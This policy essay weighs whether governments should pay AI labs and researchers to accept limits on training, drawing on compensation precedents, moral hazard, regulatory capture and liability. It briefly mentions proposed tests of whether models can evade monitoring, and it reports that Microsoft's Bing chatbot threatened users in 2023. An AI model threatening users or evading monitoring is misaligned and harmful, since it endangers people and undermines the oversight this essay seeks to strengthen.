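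Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, explains that a naive version of the limit would favor OpenAI over Anthropic because Anthropic's models split words into more tokens. Suppose two models predict the word "unbelievable" equally well, with a total loss of 2. If one treats it as a single token and the other splits it into two, their losses per token are 2 and 1, and the second model looks much closer to the limit. Dividing by the number of letters instead gives both models the same score. OpenAI employees quickly said that adjusting for this wasn't hard and that they weren't making a specific proposal yet.

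Kaplan would add three other measures: a capability score for finished models, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI speeds up AI research. Outside auditors working in the labs would check the numbers. AI has already made Anthropic's own research much faster, so a limit on that kind of acceleration could restrict Anthropic early, which makes it hard to see these measures as a trick to hold back OpenAI.

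Anthropic would benefit if labs kept using its version of the capability index, because it could influence which tests count. It would also do well under a limit on computing power. Faisal reports that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations, far fewer than outsiders had estimated. A lab with such efficient methods could make more progress under the same limit than one that relied on more chips. That might matter soon, since a commenter on Davidmanheim's post considers limits on computing power the best way to pace AI and restrictions on too-capable models "a fundamentally bad way."

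Labs behind the frontier gain from almost any of these limits, because they can keep improving up to the limit while the leaders wait. They could also refuse to sign and overtake the leaders. The ozone treaty discouraged countries from refusing to join by barring its members from trading CFCs with them, so those countries lost customers and suppliers. OpenAI's proposal has no such penalty, although OpenAI says it needs shared rules so that careful labs don't fall behind.

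## Objections to paying the people who created the risk

Whether a government lets the labs choose a limit that suits them or pays them to accept a stricter one, it rewards the companies that created the danger. Many people would find that unfair, and it could also encourage more of the behavior that made a limit necessary. The case for doing it anyway has four premises:

1. Incumbents can block a safety-centered transition, or undermine it once it has begun.
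2. A stake would change what enough of them do.
3. The benefit is worth the price, counting unfairness and bad incentives as well as money.
4. Nothing cheaper would work as well.

A government that accepts all four claims has good reason to offer incumbents a stake, but if any of them is false, it may be paying for cooperation it doesn't need or won't get.

### Whether incumbents can block it, and whether a stake would move them

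The industry needs votes to block a law, and its campaign money won few in 2026. Michael Trebilcock, a professor of law and economics in Toronto, thinks scholars often exaggerate the power of interest groups. In *The political economy of policy transitions*, he points out that many countries deregulated industries from the 1980s onward and greatly expanded environmental and safety rules over the same period, often against the wishes of concentrated interests. He thinks reform is possible when political leaders both soften the losses and appeal to voters' values.

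Labs can undermine a law more easily than they can block one. Their staff know which experiments would break the spirit of a limit without breaking its wording, and some staff could take that knowledge abroad. So the labs' cooperation after a law passes may be worth more than their consent beforehand.

A stake may not buy the cooperation of capabilities researchers, because some people won't give up their work even at full pay. *On Paying Workers to Stop Working* (2025) reports three surveys of about 7,500 Americans on whether they would stop working if they kept their wages. A majority were open to it, but a quarter refused. People were more willing to halve their hours for the same pay than to stop completely, and they preferred money from their former employer to money from the government.

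The Dutch government met this kind of resistance in 2022, when it tried to reduce nitrogen pollution by paying dairy farmers more than their farms were worth to close them. Farmers protested across the country, and one said, "I don't want a bag of money from the government." An earlier poll, however, had suggested that 40% would give up farming for the right sum.

Compensation can also fail to win support when people connect an issue with their values. Hankinson and de Benedictis-Kessner (2024) showed nearly 600 Bostonians pictures of their own neighborhoods with new housing added. Offers of compensation increased support for market-rate housing but not for affordable housing, perhaps because affordable housing made people think about their values rather than their finances. A buyout may likewise not sway a researcher who believes that AI will cure diseases.

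These surveys asked ordinary people about hypothetical offers, so they are only a rough guide to what AI researchers would do. But they suggest that a lab that moves its researchers to safety projects will meet less resistance than a government that pays them not to work. People whose jobs were threatened by automation also identified less with their work and were more willing to give it up for money. If that holds for researchers who are automating their own jobs, they may become easier to buy out, but by then their departure will slow the labs less.

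### What incumbents are owed

Under the polluter pays principle, which OECD member countries adopted in 1972, whoever causes pollution bears the cost of preventing it. Applied to AI, this would mean the labs pay for outside evaluators and better security, and absorb their own losses when a limit takes effect. The philosopher Mintz-Woo discusses two other ways to divide the costs of climate change, charging either those who benefited from the harmful activity or those best able to pay. Under either approach, the labs and their richest employees would also pay, though people who enjoyed using the products might owe something too.

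The opposing claim is that people are entitled to rely on the rules in force when they invested. Trebilcock makes this argument in a passage of *Dealing with Losers* (2014) that Policy Options reprinted. People who lose from a reform have often put money or years of training into something the old policy allowed, sometimes with the government's encouragement. Governments therefore tend to spare them. New zoning rules usually exempt existing buildings, and stricter entry requirements for doctors and lawyers don't apply to those already in practice.

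Lawyers use "grandfathering" to mean exempting existing activities from a new rule. Huber (2019) lists it among a government's options, along with compensation, a mix of the two, and no relief. A government can even charge people for harm they caused before the rules changed.

According to a review of *Dealing with Losers: The Political Economy of Policy Transitions* in Energy Regulation Quarterly, Trebilcock generally favors gradual change, compromise and explicit transition policies, usually with compensation. His reasons are mainly political, since reforms pass more easily when the losers have less to fight about. This reasoning supports paying powerful losers whether or not they deserve it.

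What AI labs and researchers deserve depends on who led them to expect stable rules. E-International Relations' *Legitimate Expectations about Stranded Fossil Fuel Reserves* argues that a government harms a company if it wrongly leads the company to expect that the rules won't change. On this view, the government then owes the company the money the company spent because of that expectation, even if the company had bad motives, but not the profits it hoped to make.

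Suppose a government promises that it won't limit AI training for ten years. A lab spends $10 billion on a data center and expects a profit of $30 billion. The government then breaks its promise, and the lab sells the equipment for $6 billion. On this view the government owes the lab $4 billion.

*Do expectations of fossil fuel owners matter?* adds that the expectation must have been reasonable, and that the government owes nothing if industry lobbying pressured it into creating the expectation. CCSI, a research center at Columbia University, goes further and rejects the idea that states owe investors stable rules. It thinks fossil fuel investors should get no compensation when government policy makes their assets worthless.

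The labs have a weak claim even under the more generous view. The Trump administration promised in July 2025 to speed up permits for data centers, but a building permit does not guarantee what the owner may train there. The labs also could not reasonably have assumed that nobody would ever restrict them. In May 2023 Altman asked the US Senate for an agency that would license powerful models. Two weeks later he, Amodei and Hassabis signed a statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war.

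Wealthy researchers who knew about the risk have an even weaker claim to compensation. A researcher who has sold $10 million of stock has recovered the cost of her training many times over. Her remaining shares were a bet on the company's future, and she had better information about the dangers than almost any other shareholder. A limit that halves their price takes away a gain she had no right to count on.

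Some employees have a claim. A recent hire who gave up a university post and moved her family from Warsaw to San Francisco for the job has earned little from it so far. She is owed what a decent employer would give anyone it let go, such as notice, the cost of moving back, and time to find another employer before her visa runs out. Neither she nor the millionaire necessarily did anything shameful. Their work was legal, many employees took it to make AI safer, and a large part of the public uses the results. Those are good reasons not to punish them, but they don't entitle anyone to taxpayers' money.

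### Paying people who are owed nothing

In 1833 the British Parliament agreed to pay £20 million to slave owners in the colonies, almost 40% of the government's budget. It gave the enslaved people nothing. Only children under six became free at once, while everyone else had to keep working as "apprentices" until 1838 or 1840. William Wilberforce and many other abolitionists accepted these terms because plantation owners were strongly represented in the House of Lords, which had to approve the law.

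The slave owners deserved none of this money. But if refusing to pay them would have prolonged slavery by ten years, the people the abolitionists wanted to free would have suffered so that the abolitionists could keep a clear conscience. A payment can therefore be right even when the recipient has no claim to it. This argument depends on whether the owners could really have blocked the law. The bargain would also have been much better if it had paid the people who had been enslaved.

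After a campaign against apprenticeship, the colonies ended it for everyone in 1838, two years before the deal would have freed most field workers. The owners lost the promised labor but kept the cash. Incumbents who know this history will ask to be paid at the start.

Voters today might well support a payment at first and later want to stop it. In *Buy-in for Buyouts*, Arel-Bundock and Pelc (2023) surveyed 6,000 Americans about schemes to compensate groups that block useful reforms. One scheme would have spent $80 billion to close coal plants that cause health costs of $309 billion a year. Of the respondents who took a side, 61% supported it. Support was 0.7 points higher on a 0-to-10 scale when the money went to coal workers instead of the industry.

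Arel-Bundock and Pelc then asked respondents about a deal to pay the coal industry over five years, in which a new government stops the payments after two. Of those who took a side, 43% approved of stopping, and 50% did so in a similar case about tax software companies. People who wanted to phase out coal were more likely to approve, so the commitment problem is worst among the reform's supporters. Arel-Bundock and Pelc suggest making larger payments at the start, though this would weaken the recipients' stake later.

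When respondents ranked reasons to oppose a buyout, they put the objection that recipients don't deserve the money above any worry about incentives. That objection would apply strongly to labs, and the sympathy for coal workers might not extend to AI researchers, who are much richer.

A government that pays the labs anyway should describe the money as the price of their cooperation. If it calls the money compensation, it implies that the labs had a right to continue, and the next company will claim the same right.

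### Refunds that pay for more data centers

Moral hazard occurs when people take more risk because someone else will bear the loss. In an invented example, a data center costs 100 to build and returns 180 unless the government bans its use, which has a probability of one half and would make it worthless. The expected return is 0.5 × 180 = 90, so nobody should build it. If the government promises to refund the full cost after a ban, the expected return rises to 0.5 × 180 + 0.5 × 100 = 140, and a company would build it.

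The company now expects a profit of 40 and taxpayers expect to lose 50. The difference of 10 is wasted, not counting the danger of what the company trains there. The legal scholar Louis Kaplow made the general argument in 1986 that relief from changes in the law works like free insurance, so people stop preparing for changes they could have foreseen.

The refund also makes the ban less likely. If companies build ten such centers, a ban costs the government 1,000, and it may hesitate to impose one. If the chance of a ban falls to a quarter, the expected return on each center rises to 0.75 × 180 + 0.25 × 100 = 160. Companies would have an extra reason to build quickly, because every new center makes a ban more expensive.

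One remedy is for the government to refund only centers that companies began before a cutoff date. A center begun later is then worth 90 again, so nobody builds it. As with payments to researchers, the cutoff has to be earlier than the announcement. Anthropic's filing gives its obligations as of a particular date, so a government could tell old commitments from new ones. But companies may still build if they expect the government to move the cutoff after enough lobbying.

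Partial payment also helps, up to a point.

| Share of the cost refunded after a ban | Expected return | What the company does | Cost to taxpayers if the ban comes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | Doesn't build | 0 |
| 20% | 100 | Breaks even | 20 |
| 50% | 115 | Builds | 50 |
| 100% | 140 | Builds | 100 |

In this example, any refund above 20% makes the center worth building. If the center would return 198 without a ban, a refund of just over 2% would be enough. Smaller refunds encourage fewer bad projects, but they will always encourage some that were almost worth building anyway.

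A government could also pay only if the labs have kept to the limit. That gives them a stake in the ban, but it doesn't prevent overbuilding if the amount still depends on what they built. Suppose the company thinks it has an 80% chance of qualifying for the refund. The expected return is 0.5 × 180 + 0.5 × 0.8 × 100 = 130, so it builds.

The payment works better if its amount is based on the company's size on some past date and it is paid only for results. Suppose the company will receive 100 after a ban if it complies, whether or not it builds the center, and it is sure it will comply. If it builds, it expects 140 − 100 = 40. If it doesn't, it expects 0.5 × 100 = 50, so it leaves the site empty.

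Canada ran a similar buyout for wine growers, but a buyout of AI labs would be harder to verify. After a 1988 trade agreement with the United States, Canada paid growers $8,100 an acre to pull out low-quality vines. More than 70% of vineyards in British Columbia took part, and the area under vines in the province fell from 3,456 acres to 1,047 in a year. An inspector can see that a field has no vines or that a lab has surrendered its chips, but nobody can check that the lab's staff have forgotten a training method.

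Another kind of moral hazard affects companies that haven't yet been regulated. If one industry gets paid for dropping its opposition to a reform, others may hold out for payment too. Arel-Bundock and Pelc think this matters most when a government regulates cases one at a time. A company that sees the maker of one harmful chemical get paid has a reason to fight rules on its own chemical.

Pacing AI would probably take a series of decisions, since officials would have to revise any limit as methods improved. If they paid the labs for the first limit, they should expect the labs to want payment for every revision. To avoid that, the original agreement could also cover later changes.

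But refusing to pay can also be expensive. In 1985 Congress considered replacing farm subsidies with direct payments that would end after six years. The plan would have cost an estimated $51 billion over the first three years, and Republicans rejected it as too expensive. The existing program then cost $25.8 billion in the next year alone.

### How a stake can turn into control

Capture means that a regulated industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Suppose a law pays each lab $1 billion for every year in which its models pass a safety test. The people who know most about frontier models work at the labs, so officials ask them to draft the test. The labs propose tests that they know how to run and that their models are likely to pass. A few years later the test no longer matches the dangers, but changing it would put $1 billion a year at risk for each lab. The labs now have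 the money and expertise to defend the outdated test, and the officials who could challenge them may hope to work for them one day.

A systematic study cited by Casper and colleagues found that many tests meant to show whether models are harmless mostly reflected how capable the models were. A law that rewarded labs for good scores on those tests would pay them for capabilities research.

The experts whom officials might consult often have industry ties too. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, a 2024 article, called for strong evidence of risk before governments commit to far-reaching policies. Casper and colleagues found that five of its 17 authors had business ties that it didn't disclose. One was Meta's vice president of AI research, and others had co-founded AI or data companies. The authors later added a note that some of them had unlisted affiliations, but didn't say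 what these were. Research that Casper and colleagues cite also found that most computer science professors it examined had at some point worked for large technology companies or taken their money.

None of this proves that the experts were wrong or that anyone bought their opinions. Several of the 17 had no such ties, and a sincere academic could have reached the same conclusion. The evidence that labs try to influence definitions is firmer. In 2022 OpenAI told European officials that general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 shouldn't automatically count as high-risk under the AI Act. The final law put such models in a separate category with lighter duties, though other companies and some governments had also argued for that.

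Defenders of a role for the labs reply that regulators need the labs' knowledge. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, lists tasks that only a developer can take the main responsibility for, such as checking its training data for security problems and watching for illicit use of its models. He proposes that governments authorize several private bodies to certify labs that volunteer. A certified lab would be protected from lawsuits over harm that customers cause by misusing its models.

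This protection from lawsuits gives the lab a stake in the system, because the lab would lose it if the system collapsed. It costs taxpayers nothing directly. But people harmed by a misused model might be unable to sue its developer, so the burden of securing the labs' cooperation could fall on them. Labs might also choose the most lenient certifier, although Ball includes safeguards against this and the government would oversee every certifier.

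A safe transition needs the labs' knowledge, but that doesn't mean the labs should decide what counts as safe. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in February 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on the causes. A law could have required one without giving Microsoft any say in the safety standard. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that independent supervisors, not paid by the labs, read a full record of each important decision. The record would include objections from people whose pay and promotion didn't depend on the decision going through. If researchers follow Bengio's call to leave the labs, regulators could also hire some of them.

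Rosenbacke and colleagues note that bank supervision began as an agreement among banks and only later became law, which is a hopeful precedent for letting labs take part early. But a lab that receives $1 billion a year under a voluntary agreement will have a good reason to block any law that would change it.

### Doing without payment

Governments can sometimes reduce resistance without giving anyone money. *Public Preferences for Economic Reforms Are Shaped More by Design Than Cost* reports on surveys of 10,000 people in five countries, about 70% of whom strongly opposed an immediate doubling of energy prices. Compensation nearly halved the opposition, and so did phasing in the increase or limiting it to heavy users. Labs may not respond as households did, and phasing in limits on AI gives them time to train dangerous models first. Still, a government should at least try designing the policy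 better before offering labs money.

It could also use the law to change what the labs do, with or without their agreement.

| Policy | What the government needs from the labs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Liability for harm | Records, which courts can demand | A lab can't pay for a catastrophe |
| Tax on training | Accurate figures for computing power | A lab that expects a huge prize may pay and continue |
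| Licensing | Access to models and staff, as a condition of the license | Regulators may depend on the labs' own tests |
| Prohibition without payment | Access to data centers, which inspectors can enforce | Work may move abroad or into hiding |

Liability makes a lab pay for damage after it happens, which works well when the lab can afford to pay. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage, an expected cost of $100 billion. A lab worth $1 trillion can lose at most that much, so its own expected loss is only $10 billion. If a catastrophe killed everyone, nobody would be left to sue. Compulsory insurance would help with damage that is too large for a lab to pay for but small enough for an insurer to cover, since insurers would charge careless labs more. No insurer could cover the worst cases.

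A tax on large training runs charges labs in advance, and the revenue could support technicians and other workers who lose their jobs. But the tax has to be very high to slow a race. A lab that thinks one training run might win it a market worth $500 billion won't cancel the run over a tax of $2 billion. Licensing gives the government a direct veto. It may also give existing labs scarcity rents by keeping out competitors, so they might support it without further payment.

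US law has long allowed governments to ban an activity without paying the people who lose money. In 1877 Peter Mugler built a brewery in Kansas, where beer was legal. The state then banned alcohol, which cut the brewery's value from $10,000 to at most $2,500. The US Supreme Court ruled in 1887 that Kansas owed him nothing, because a state may stop uses of property that it considers harmful to the public. Later decisions made exceptions, chiefly for rules that leave land with no economic use. An AI lab would have a weaker claim to compensation than Mugler did, since its chips could still run existing models and its leaders had asked for regulation.

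So within one country, a determined government can pass and enforce any of these policies without the labs' consent. It needs their consent mainly when they control enough votes to stop the law. The midterm results suggest they control few votes in Congress, although a bill would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

Consent matters much more across borders. The United States can't tax or inspect a lab in China, and a lab that dislikes American rules could try to move its research to a friendlier country. But the United States would need the consent of foreign governments, and paying OpenAI's shareholders wouldn't obtain it. American officials could do more to keep research from moving by restricting chip exports, at least while other countries depend on those chips.

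Information that only a few employees have is the hardest thing for a government to compel, but it can pay those employees to disclose it for much less than it would cost to win over whole companies. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives people who report serious financial misconduct between 10% and 30% of the money it collects, if the penalties exceed $1 million. Under a similar rule for AI, an engineer who reported a secret training run that led to a $5 billion fine would receive at least $500 million from the money paid by the lab, enough to outweigh even a large holding of shares. She might still stay silent out of loyalty or fear, and the scheme would have no effect until labs were subject to a binding limit.
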